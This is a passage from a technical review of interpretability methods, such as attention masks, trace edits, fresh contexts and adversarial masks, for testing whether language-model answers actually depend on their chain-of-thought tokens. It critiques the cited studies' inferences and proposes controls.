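In *CRISP*, Lan, Dai and Li (2026) averaged the attention weights over all the heads in each layer of two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, as the models answered school-level maths problems. In the early layers, attention was spread widely over the reasoning trace. In deeper layers, the answer tokens attended mainly to the marker that closes the trace, and less and less to the reasoning. Lan and colleagues infer that the model compresses its reasoning into the marker's hidden state.

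They then tested whether the marker's attention identifies the important steps. They scored each step by the average attention its tokens received from the marker, summed over all layers and heads, then deleted steps from the trace and measured the perplexity of the final answer. Deleting the highest-scoring steps raised perplexity sharply, deleting the lowest-scoring steps raised it only slightly, and deleting random steps had an effect in between.

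The pruning test is good evidence that the marker attends to steps that matter. It doesn't show that information from those steps reaches the answer through the marker, because deleting a step removes every route from that step to the answer. The answer tokens can no longer read the step directly, and later tokens can't pass on its information. The results would be the same if the answer tokens read the important steps directly and the marker merely attended to them too. The attention maps don't resolve this either, since heads with nothing useful to read may be using the marker as an attention sink. Blocking the answer's attention to the marker would test the idea more directly, but Lan and colleagues don't report doing this.

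They did use the scores to shorten traces, and after fine-tuning on the shortened traces, the 7-billion-parameter model used 58% fewer tokens at about the same average accuracy. This is weak support for the marker's role, because the method mostly rewrites steps instead of selecting them, and a much larger model then repairs the shortened traces. On a set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy was 70.6% without the repairs, 84.2% with them, and 87.4% for the original model.

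Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkLess*, found the same concentration of attention in an 8-billion-parameter model and call it information migration. As further evidence, they inserted a closing marker every 16 tokens in the traces of a 7-billion-parameter model and compared the markers' last-layer hidden states. Neighbouring markers had a similarity of about 0.9, and even early ones resembled the final one. They take this to mean that most of the useful reasoning reaches the marker early in the trace.

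That reading has two problems. The inserted token is the same each time and serves the same purpose, so its hidden states would probably be similar whatever the trace contained. The comparison also uses the last layer's output, which later positions never attend to, because each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. The last layer's output is used only to predict the next token, which after a closing marker is likely to be the same formatting every time. Comparing middle-layer states, with markers from unrelated questions as a baseline, would better show what information is available to the answer.

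The ThinkLess method raises another difficulty. It inserts the closing marker as soon as the trace begins, so the model writes no reasoning, yet it still often answers correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this appears to challenge their hypothesis, since there is no reasoning to migrate. They suggest that the marker has come to represent reasoning that the model does internally. A simpler explanation is that the model can answer many of these questions without a trace, as Boppana and colleagues found for questions that rely on recall.

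The closing marker can hold information from the whole trace, and answers attend to it heavily. The image-strip experiments show that formatting tokens carry information to an answer in at least one model. The closing marker therefore probably acts as a relay token, but neither CRISP nor ThinkLess demonstrates this.

### Positions that help for other reasons

A token can also affect the answer without passing on anything from the rest of the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplication problems with no worked examples and made it answer immediately. Inserting about 100 tokens of counting ("1 2 3 …") before the answer raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the counting tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, which suggests that the gain didn't come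 from the model using these positions to work on the problem. In another set of runs with a lower starting point, accuracy was 41.8% without the counting tokens, 47.2% with them, and 48.8% when they were blocked from attending to the earlier text.

The hidden states at the blocked positions contained no information about the problem, so the improvement can't have come from calculations made there. The researchers suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or have a positional effect. For example, extra tokens take softmax weight from other tokens and move the answer further from the question. If a mask kept such tokens, a reader might look for meaning in the numbers even though only their presence affected the answer.

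On another task, filler positions did contain information about the problem. The model had to count the variables in a short piece of code, with either animal names or Fibonacci numbers as filler. A probe trained on the average hidden state across the filler at layer 75 predicted the correct answer 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% by chance. Copying early-layer hidden states from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference in the model's accuracy between the two fillers. Copying a single position recovered almost nothing, so the benefit was spread across the filler, like the pointer across several tokens in the vision-language model.

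In one task, a list of animal names contained clues to the answer to a coding question. In the other, a string of numbers helped the model even though it contained no information about the problem. Reading the words at a kept position can't distinguish these cases. An answer-row mask can't either, because it shows only that the answer is preserved when the position is visible.

### What an answer-row mask does establish

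If the answer stays the same under the mask, the hidden states at the visible positions were enough to produce it. This shows which positions the model can read from when it answers, but not which tokens the information originally came from. Someone who wants to save memory could use this result to discard the stored keys and values at the other positions before the model answers, regardless of which tokens contributed to the ones that remain.

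An answer-row mask supports a stronger conclusion in two situations. The first is when it hides the entire trace and every formatting token between the trace and the answer. The answer position can then attend only to itself and to positions before the trace, so the most the model could learn about the trace is its length, which it could infer from the gap in positions. If the answer stays the same under this mask, the model can produce it from the question alone, although it may still have used the trace without the mask.

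In the other case, all the visible trace tokens come from an early part of the trace and the mask hides everything after them. Suppose the answer position can attend only to "4 × 6 = 24" and the question. The hidden states at those tokens are the same as if the model had stopped writing there, so if it still answers "19", it didn't need the second equation. This is nearly the same test as cutting a trace short and forcing an answer, and it fails if even one later token, such as a full stop, is left visible. To draw a similar conclusion about a token in the middle of the trace, a researcher also has to block later tokens from attending to it.

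## Blocking the indirect routes, and what that costs

To stop information from travelling through relay tokens, a researcher has to restrict attention at more than the answer position. One option is to hide a token from all later positions and recompute their hidden states. Another is to edit the text and run the model again. The most drastic option is to give the model a fresh context that contains only the chosen text. Stronger interventions also make the input less like the text the model normally processes.

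| Intervention | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a token from the answer position | Direct reads | Later hidden states, later text | Attention weights at the answer position |
| Hide it from all later positions | Direct reads, later hidden states | Later text | Attention weights at every later position |
| Delete it and rerun | Direct reads, later hidden states | Later text | Positions, fluency |
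| Replace it and rerun | Direct reads, later hidden states | Later text | Fluency, and the new text adds information |
| Use a fresh context with only the chosen text | Every route through the hidden states of omitted text, including the question | The wording of the chosen text | Positions, fluency, familiarity of the input |

### Hiding the question from the answer

CASE, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the weakest of these interventions, since it hides the question only from the answer tokens. If z is the question, h the hidden states at the trace's positions and y the answer, the result they prove about this mask can be written as

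p(y | z, h) = p(y | h)

The mask does not remove question information that is already in h.

CASE also fine-tunes the model to rely on its trace, but most of the improvement came from the mask. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's combined faithfulness score rose from 0.165 to 0.627 with the mask alone, to 0.217 with the training alone, and to 0.646 with both. Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE scored on average 37% higher than the strongest competing method at about the same accuracy.

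On true/false questions, hiding the whole question also hides the statement the model has to judge. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the share of question tokens they hid on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They then measured how often the answer changed after they replaced the trace with dots, the trace with one that argued for a different answer, or the question with a different one:

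| Question tokens hidden | Accuracy | Changed by dots | Changed by a different trace | Changed by a different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8% | 32.6% | 99.2% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 74.4% | 85.2% | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| 80% | 76.6% | 93.0% | 83.4% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 71.4% | 95.0% | 74.6% | 65.0% |

The main experiments use 80%. With 500 test questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the small differences between settings mean little. The rise in the "dots" column is partly automatic, because a model has almost nothing to base an answer on when the mask hides the question and the trace is a row of dots. The column shows that the masked model needs its trace, but it is weak evidence that the unmasked model needed its trace too.

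The last column suggests that an indirect route was open. With the whole question hidden and the trace's words fixed, swapping the question still changed 65% of the answers. Some would have changed anyway, because the model sampled its answers at random. But the model was right 71.4% of the time, so if the question had no effect, two samples would both be correct at least 0.714² = 51% of the time and differ at most 49% of the time. The new question must therefore have influenced many of the answers, probably through the hidden states of the trace. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the model losing information it needs for a true/false decision. That could explain why its answers became less stable, but not why they depended on a question it could not attend to.

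The measure may pick up other effects too. Wang and colleagues deleted the question from ARC-Easy before the model answered, but swapping the question still changed 20.2% of answers. At 93.8% accuracy, sampling alone should change at most 12%. If the answer options stayed in the prompt, they may have changed along with the question. StrategyQA has no answer options, so this explanation would not apply to it.

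### Hiding a token from every later position

Hiding a token from every later position closes all the paths through the hidden states, but only if the mask covers every layer and head and the model processes the trace again with the mask in place. Keys and values reused from an ordinary run still contain information from the hidden token. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a narrower mask. As models processed recorded replies, the researchers blocked every reply position from attending to an empty reasoning block before the reply, but only in the heads that attended most to that block. About 90% of the heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it 10% or more. The unmasked heads could still attend to the block.

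A model can depend heavily on the tokens between the source and the answer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 language models on prompts that gave a passage, then a question, then a list of answer options. Blocking the options from attending to the passage lowered average accuracy across four datasets by 26.8 percentage points, to 42.5%, even though all other attention was unchanged and the answer position could still attend to the passage directly. In the image-strip experiment, by contrast, either route was enough by itself, so whether a model can do without one route may depend on the task.

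A wide mask leaves the words and their positions unchanged, but it shifts attention weights at every later position. If a later token relied heavily on the masked one, its attention moves to other tokens, and the tokens after it then read from an altered hidden state. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* that models represent different kinds of reasoning step, such as breaking down a goal or drawing a deduction, in distinguishable ways. By masking attention, they also found that these representations at the start of a step depended on the preceding reasoning. So hiding an earlier passage could change how the model represents a later step, even if that step's content is still available.

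### Deleting and replacing text

Editing the text needs no access to the model's attention, so it also works on models available only through an online service. Deleting a single token blocks the same routes as masking it from all later positions, but it also moves the later tokens closer to the question and can leave broken text. Deleting both copies of "24" from the pens trace gives "4 × 6 = . − 5 = 19.", which the model would be unlikely to write itself.

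Replacing "24" with a neutral symbol keeps the layout but gives the model an unusual string to process. Replacing it with another number looks more natural but makes both equations false, as in "4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 5 = 19." If the answer then changes, the cause could be the presence of "26" rather than the absence of "24".

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested both kinds of edit on 13 models that had to complete maths problems from altered reasoning. Skipping steps lowered small models' accuracy by about 10%, while inserting a mathematical error lowered it by 50% to 60%. Larger models were much less affected by the errors. Replacing steps with wrong ones could therefore make the original steps look far more important than removing them would.

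*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) finds that reasoning models are mostly robust to edits to their traces but are sensitive to style, and that edits significantly affect how efficiently they reason. Replacing part of a trace with a plain symbol could therefore give a different result from replacing it with a fluent paraphrase, even when both remove the same information.

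### Why an edited trace needs a forced answer

If a model can keep writing after its reasoning trace is edited, it may recover what the edit removed. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured this on AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult competition maths problems whose answers are whole numbers. They removed the whole trace and let three models respond freely. OLMo-3.1-32B still solved 28.3% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46.3%, because they reasoned afresh in the reply. Both models scored zero when Chen and colleagues made each reply begin with "Thus, the answer is".

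The main results use the forced answer. Forcing the answer made almost no difference to accuracy when the original trace was intact, so it doesn't seem to interfere with reading the answer from a complete trace. But a correct forced answer may not have come from the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%, the three models scored 36% to 47% with a forced answer and no trace. An edit that leaves accuracy at 45% on that test may therefore have removed everything useful from the trace.

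### Numbers, prose and order

Chen and colleagues collected ten traces per AIME problem and edited them in several ways. For GPT-OSS-120B, they also repeated each test with the question removed from the prompt:

| Edit to the trace | Accuracy with question | Accuracy without question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Mask all letters | 96.0% | 92.8% |
| Shuffle the lines | 90.9% | 91.3% |
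| Mask all letters and shuffle the lines | 90.6% | 54.0% |
| Mask the final answer wherever it appears | 73.3% | 63.7% |
| Mask all letters and the final answer | 68.1% | 18.8% |
| Mask all digits | 0% | 0% |

Masking the digits reduced accuracy to zero, but it also hid the answer. In the row where only the answer was masked, the model still solved 73.3% of the problems, far more than the 4% it solved with no trace, so it must have recovered many answers from the remaining text. In one trace, the last step is "21+49 = 70", and hiding the "70" leaves a simple addition. Masking the other digits as well removed all the remaining accuracy, so those recoveries depended on the numbers.

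Masking the prose raised accuracy by 4.7 points, but deleting it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. These results cover only 30 different problems, so they can't establish that prose is harmful, but they do show that the model could usually answer without it when it had the question, the numbers and their order. When the question was missing and the lines were shuffled, masking the letters lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 54.0%. The prose was redundant only when the model could get the same information elsewhere, which a test that removes one thing at a time would not reveal.

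Shuffling lines lowered accuracy on AIME by less than 0.5 points for all three models. The order of lines matters more when the answer is a long, ordered text. On CodeElo, where the model has to write a working program, shuffling lowered OLMo's accuracy by 9.6 points and GPT-OSS's by 6.9. On GPQA-Diamond, it lowered OLMo's by 2.5. The paper extends its claim of a drop below 0.5 points to these two benchmarks, but its results don't support that.

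He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, also forced an immediate answer and obtained similar results on maths problems with four other models. Shuffling the sentences in a trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy to the level of an empty trace, even though the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled traces. When they gave Qwen3-32B only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its traces on an older AIME test, it answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems correctly. The right answer was already stated in 16%, 38% and 68% of these partial traces. In these tests, the models seem to rely mostly on a stated result.

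The model processed each edited trace again, without the hidden states from the original run. The words alone were enough for most of the AIME answers, so those answers didn't need the original hidden states. This doesn't rule out relay tokens, because the model forms new hidden states when it reads the edited text.

### A fresh context

A researcher can also put only the selected text into a new prompt. The model then never processes the omitted passages, so information from them can't reach the answer through hidden states. This also removes the risk of overlooking a formatting token that holds information from the whole trace.

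The new prompt may be hard to interpret, though. A context with only "24" and "5" doesn't indicate whether to add, subtract or do something else. If the researcher adds "How many pens are left after selling 5 of 24?", the model will probably answer correctly, but the added question specifies the subtraction. If the model fails without that question, the selected tokens may still be the ones it used in the original context.

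Research on images shows how much recomputing from selected input can matter. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested whether a model's features for one part of an object describe only that part. In their first test, they masked the features after the model had processed the whole picture. In bird photos, features from the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as features from the head did.

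Some of this could reflect real correlations, such as birds with dark heads often having dark wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared it with a two-stage method. The first stage divides the image into parts, and the second processes each part again with attention blocked between parts. A wing's features then depend only on the wing's region of the image, which substantially reduced the leakage. Running a vision model twice takes roughly twice the computation.

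In the second stage, soft masks let some information leak between parts, while hard masks blocked the gradients needed to train the first stage. So Aniraj and colleagues also tested a straight-through estimator.

The same approach can't fully isolate part of a reasoning trace, because the model generated each token from the ones before it. The wording of a selected passage can therefore reflect an earlier passage that was omitted, whereas the pixels of a wing in an image don't depend on how the model interpreted the head.

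### The text route remains

In the pens trace, "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19.", suppose a researcher hides both copies of "24" from all later positions. The model recomputes every hidden state without them, but the trace still says "19" and the model can copy it. Deleting both copies or replacing them with a symbol also leaves the "19". So does a fresh context that contains nothing else from the trace. In every version, **the written "19" owes its value to the "24" that the model read when it wrote it.**

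Hiding the "19" as well doesn't fully solve the problem. The model wrote the second equation to continue from the first, so the choice to subtract 5 may also depend on "24". To remove everything that "24" could have influenced, the researcher would have to hide all the text after it, and the test would no longer be about "24" alone. The researcher could instead change the "24" and have the model write the rest again, as Bogdan and colleagues did with whole sentences. But the later text can then change, so the experiment no longer tests the original trace.

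An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the text route can matter. They trained small transformers to combine a sequence of up to 128 rotations, with 60 possible results. One group learned to write the running result after every rotation and was correct on every sequence length. The last running result is the answer, so the answer position only has to copy it, and a sparse mask could hide all the earlier ones. But models that learned to write fewer running results stayed at chance, about 1.7%. The models needed those earlier results to produce the last one.

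He and colleagues explain this by the fixed number of layers in a transformer, which limits how many steps a single pass can perform in sequence. Writing a result as text lets the next pass start from it, so the model can carry out a longer calculation than its layers allow in one pass. Much of the calculation in a long trace therefore uses the text route, and editing or masking the finished trace tests only the last part of that calculation.

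### Isolating steps while the model writes them

Another approach is to control what the model can read while it produces each step. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, an earlier study from Anthropic, had models split a question into simpler questions and answer those in separate contexts. This greatly increased measured faithfulness but kept only some of the performance gain from an ordinary reasoning trace.

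*Causal Chain of Thought* (Gjoreski, October 2026) introduced CausalCoT, which breaks a problem into small sub-questions and arranges them in a graph, with an arrow from each result to the steps that use it. The model answers each sub-question in an isolated context that contains only the results that sub-question directly depends on.

For the pens question, the first sub-question could be "How many pens are in 4 boxes of 6?" The second context would contain the result, "24", and ask how many remain after selling 5. The "4" and "6" could then influence "19" only through "24". CausalCoT limits the text route to known links but doesn't remove it. If someone corrects a wrong "26" to "24", the correction should carry through to the steps that use it. Gjoreski reports that local corrections do spread predictably.

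Across a range of reasoning benchmarks, CausalCoT raised the causal sensitivity of intermediate steps by an average of 12 percentage points over the strongest competing method, and by up to 21, with competitive accuracy. Higher sensitivity is expected from this design, since a model with only "24" and "5" in its context has little else to base its answer on. The isolation also depends on the sub-questions. Whatever writes them has access to the whole problem, so it could produce a sub-question such as "Is 19 the number left?", which would reveal the answer before the model did the subtraction.

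CausalCoT also can't identify what the answer depended on in a trace the model has already written with access to everything. It produces a new trace under different conditions, and the model may solve the problem differently under them. It is most useful to a developer who can require the deployed model to reason this way, because the links then describe the process that produces the answers people use.

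## Why a mask that preserves the answer can still name the wrong tokens

Even if a researcher blocks every indirect route, a fitted mask can misidentify the tokens an answer depends on. The mask shows that the model can produce the answer from the kept tokens, but the model may use other tokens when there is no mask, and the mask itself may change how the model works.

### Interchangeable tokens

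Suppose the result appears twice in the pens trace: "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19." If the model can answer from either "19", neither is necessary. Two masks then tie for smallest, and the optimiser returns only one.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, prepared traces for sums such as 204 + 443. The trace for that sum stated "the sum is 647" and then repeated the number in a reminder to output only "647". When the researchers changed only the second mention, the model always answered with the original sum. When they changed both, it answered with the new number 99.2% of the time. Anyone who tested only the second mention would have thought it irrelevant.

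Fitting the mask several times from different starting points can reveal such alternatives. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. Suppose the pens trace has three minimal sets: the first "19", the second "19", and the group "24", "−", "5". Their intersection contains the tokens that every sufficient set must include, and here it is empty. Their union contains the five tokens that could help produce the answer. A token outside the union, such as the first "=", is never needed.

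If the search misses a minimal set, the intersection can be too large and the union too small. For example, if five fits all keep the second "19", that token may look necessary only because the optimiser never found a set that keeps the first "19" instead. Hiding only the second "19" would settle whether it is necessary.

A more systematic approach is to hide each set after finding it and fit the mask again. In this example, the search would find one "19", then the other, then the subtraction, and then no more sets. To change the answer, a researcher would have to hide at least one token from each set, which means both copies of "19" and part of the subtraction. This reasoning assumes that showing the model more tokens never changes a preserved answer, which can be false because extra tokens compete for attention.

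Different results don't always indicate redundancy, because the optimiser may have missed the smallest set. De Cao and colleagues, who developed DiffMask, also fitted masks for a small sentiment classifier on individual sentences of up to 25 words and compared them with an exhaustive search. The fit found an optimal set for only 33% of the sentences, and a reasoning trace is a much larger search problem.

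Fitting a mask can also end with a set of tokens that only looks minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that removing any single component may break a circuit while removing several leaves it working. Two kept tokens that cancel each other could have this effect, so removing tokens one at a time can't confirm that a kept set is minimal.

### How often alternatives exist

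A researcher can test every subset of a small group of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this with groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions that involve an intermediate step. For example, the intermediate step in a question about *The Lion King* was "Simba" and the answer was "Scar". When Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on a question that asked only for the intermediate step, the models ranked that step above the final answer in 28 of 32 cases.

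In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. The share ranged from 3 of 10 cases in Qwen3-1.7B to 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was more confident). Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory because he chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. If the pattern also holds for reasoning tokens, a single fitted mask is least trustworthy when the model is unsure.

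Circuit research has found the same lack of uniqueness. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many circuits that perfectly reproduced a small network's behaviour, and several valid interpretations of each. Researchers disagree about whether such alternatives are equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, finds that its circuits are not interchangeable.

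Two sets of kept tokens can preserve the same answer but lead to different answers when the trace is edited. If the second equation is changed to "25 − 5 = 19", a mask that keeps only "19" should give 19, while one that keeps "25", "−" and "5" should give 20. The unmasked model's answer to the edited trace suggests which set the model relies on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, also recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms are each sufficient. But other experiments by Kang and colleagues show that an edit that introduces an error can also change how the model treats the trace.

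### Masks that produce an answer

A mask on a trace of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 adjustable numbers, and the optimiser uses them to reproduce an answer that may be a single token. So it can find a mask that preserves the answer but doesn't show how the model originally reached it.

The freedom is greatest when each head has its own mask. If a head's unmasked weights are wⱼ, adding

mⱼ = ln(tⱼ/wⱼ) + c

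to the scores changes them to any positive weights tⱼ that sum to one. The constant c has no effect on the result, because softmax ignores a number added to every score. A low enough c makes every mⱼ zero or negative, so a mask that can only suppress tokens is just as flexible. For example, penalties of 3.87, 3.18 and 0 turn weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The third token now provides most of the head's output, although the head barely used it before.

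A mask shared by all heads can't set each head's weights separately, and a mask that only keeps or blocks tokens is even more limited. A search over these yes/no masks can also go wrong because it checks each mask against the known answer. This hindsight bias led De Cao and colleagues to predict masks from hidden states. In one of their examples, a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest sufficient set of tokens keeps a single 8, since one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. But the model must have counted both digits in the full sequence, because it was right more than 99% of the time.

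The same thing happens with text. De Cao and colleagues asked a model where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl, and gave it a passage containing the answer, "Stanford University". Exhaustive search kept essentially only the answer and discarded even the question. A model given only "Stanford University" will probably return it whatever the question was. Their predicted masks also kept words from the question, the verb "practice" and the other places the model could have chosen. A mask that keeps only the "19" in the pens trace could mislead in the same way, because a model may repeat the only result it is given.

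Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, measured the size of this bias. They studied networks that pass information along the links of a graph, much as attention passes it between positions. In a test task, the network had to decide whether a graph had more links of one colour than of another. It always answered correctly, so it must have used every link of both colours. The researchers checked how many of these links each method found:

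| Method | Useful links found | Kept links that were useful |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search on each example | 16.7% | 100% |
| Mask fitted to each example | 26.2% | 96.7% |
| Mask predicted for unseen examples | 100% | 98.8% |

Nearly every link the fitted masks kept was useful, but the masks missed about three-quarters of the useful links. If this carries over to reasoning traces, a fitted mask is better evidence that the tokens it keeps matter than that the tokens it hides don't.

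The bias also appeared in a real question-answering network with three layers. In masks fitted to each example, 91.0% of the kept links were in the top layer and 0.4% were in the bottom one. In predicted masks, 51.6% were in the bottom layer. Accuracy fell by 26% when Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed the bottom layer and by 7% when they removed the top one, so the fitted masks had preserved the answers while keeping links mostly in the layer that mattered less.

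### Controls for a fitted mask

The simplest control is to compare the fitted mask with random masks of the same size. If random sets of ten tokens preserve the answer just as well as the fitted ten, the choice of tokens tells us little. The answer may come from the question, for example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula that can put a number on this comparison. If b of B random sets do at least as well as the fitted one, then

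p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

With 20 random sets, p can't be lower than about 0.048, even if none of them does as well. With 99, it can reach 0.01.

This is a lenient test, because the optimiser may have tried hundreds of masks while each random set gets one attempt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore applies the whole method to each comparison case, such as a network with random weights. In one of its experiments, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in networks with random weights. For a reasoning trace, a comparable control would refit the mask after swapping in a trace from a different question. If the optimiser can get "19" from equally few tokens of a trace about train times, its success on the pens trace is unremarkable.

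Random controls can also miss tokens that matter for a generic reason. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either. Their activity was nearly constant, so they apparently carried no information about the particular question. Formatting tokens could play a similar role in a trace. To check, a researcher could replace the hidden states at the kept tokens with those from a trace that has the same layout but a different result. If the answer doesn't change to match the new result, the kept tokens probably weren't supplying the answer.

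Another control is to fit a mask to a wrong answer. Suppose ten tokens are enough to make the model give its original answer, "19", and a different ten are enough to make it answer "21". The first mask is then weak evidence about how the model reached "19". It would be stronger evidence if even a hundred tokens couldn't produce "21". A mask can easily produce a wrong number that appears in the trace by keeping that number and hiding its competitors, so it makes sense to test wrong answers that appear in the trace separately from those that don't.

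The most thorough remedy is to predict the masks, as in the table above. Schlichtkrull and colleagues limit the predictor to the information the network has when it uses a link. For attention in layer 20, for example, the predictor would use the hidden states after layer 19 at the answer position and at a token's position to decide whether the answer position needs that token.

Predicted masks can still be wrong, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested theirs. Predictors from five training runs produced similar masks, with a kappa score of 0.65 on the question-answering network (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Removing a random quarter of the kept links also greatly reduced performance, which suggests that few of those links were unnecessary. On reasoning traces, the main obstacle would be the compute needed to run the model on many long traces to train a predictor.

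### Hidden tokens that cancel out

Hiding every unselected token at once can conceal that some of them affected the answer. Suppose the pens trace ends "24 − 5 = 19. The teacher's 21 is wrong." A mask that keeps only "19" preserves the answer, so the last sentence looks irrelevant. But if the researcher makes "21" visible again without "is wrong", the model may switch to 21. In the full trace, "is wrong" prevented that switch. The mask concealed this effect by removing the false answer and its correction together.

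*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) found that the equivalent problem inside a model can be severe. The researchers split the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into 38,912 simple pieces, of which only about 10,000 did anything. They then looked for the pieces that particular predictions depended on.

An ordinary mask keeps the selected pieces and switches off all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested adversarial masks, in which an optimiser sets each unselected piece anywhere between off and fully on, choosing the combination that does the most damage. If zⱼ is 1 for selected pieces and 0 for the rest, the test looks for the largest value of

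D(m), with each mⱼ between zⱼ and 1

where D measures the change in output. If the unselected pieces are truly irrelevant, no combination of them should change the prediction much.

After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The results for two selections were:

| How the researchers chose the pieces | Pieces | "her" under an ordinary mask | "her" under an adversarial mask |
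|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masks | 6 | 0.895 | under 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces more than meet the usual standard for explaining the prediction, since the probability of "her" rose from 0.586 to 0.895 under the mask. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this increase as a warning sign. The six pieces were enough to favour "her", but the mask had also removed the pathways that favour other words, along with whatever normally suppresses those pathways. Choosing pieces with random masks instead of adversarial ones gave a set of 14, which also failed the adversarial test.

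In a second example, an ordinary mask steers the model the way a mask fitted to a wrong answer does. For "The prince lost", ordinary masking again selected six pieces, and the model predicted "his" with them. When the researchers ran the *princess* sentence with the same six pieces, the model also predicted "his".

Ordinary masking can even make an essential part of the model look dispensable. In one text, the model had to predict the closing bracket after an opening angle bracket. Ordinary masks selected 14 pieces of the model, and adversarial masks selected 158. In the full model, removing those of the 158 that write the output of attention in layer 1 lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When the masks kept the rest of the 158, the probability stayed at about 1.000 under an ordinary mask but fell to 0.021 under an adversarial one.

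Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem to affect most methods that use masks to find important parts of a network, but their evidence comes from pieces of one small model's weights, not tokens. The same test would be easy to apply to a trace. An optimiser would leave the kept tokens visible and search for the hidden tokens that change the answer most when revealed. In the pens example, it would find "21". Fitting the mask against this optimiser would then force the mask to keep either "21" and its correction, or the correction alone.

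An adversary can also be too strong. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested their general method for selecting pieces, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation and 40.2 after 320. Some of this divergence may come from the adversary combining many tiny, irrelevant effects that would never line up by chance. Requiring complete resistance to the adversary could then mark almost everything as important. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how strict to be, but they suggest considering which changes people would realistically make. For a reasoning trace, a reasonable limit would be to let the adversary reveal only whole sentences at full strength.

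### Changing a number changes how the model works

A model may also respond to the test itself. Kang and colleagues set out to measure whether GPT-OSS-20B uses its written steps when it adds two three-digit numbers. They made 256 traces with the same wording and different numbers. For 111 + 435, the working was:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The researchers changed one number in a step and checked what the model wrote next. If they changed the second "511" to "611", a model that used the changed number would continue with 641, while one that got the sum from elsewhere would write 541. Averaged over five steps, the model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it did so only about half the time.

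The model may often ignore its written steps, or it may use them until one looks wrong. Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after the change and labelled 60 of the traces by hand. In 73.3% of these, the model explicitly pointed out the error and corrected it. In 13.3%, it carried the error through the working but still gave the correct sum, and in 10%, it added an extra step that brought the working back to the right result. It followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.3%. The model could clearly detect the changes, so it may have been relying on the steps less because of them.

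In the next experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the written number but replaced its hidden state in a single layer with one from a run that contained a different number. For the step "511 + 30", the model mostly used the replacement when they made it in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave the original sum when they made it in earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits. This check would respond to a replacement made before it but miss one made in the middle layers, and a replacement in the late layers would come after the model had computed its sum.

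They then tested whether the response involves attention. They recorded the model's attention weights on 20 other sums with nothing changed, and imposed those weights on the 256 traces with a changed number. This forced the model to read the trace as it normally would. As a control, they also imposed weights from 20 runs that did contain a changed number:

| Attention weights | Followed the changed number |
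|---|---|
| Model free to adjust them | 21.1% |
| From runs with a changed number | 14.7% |
| From ordinary runs | 73.3% |

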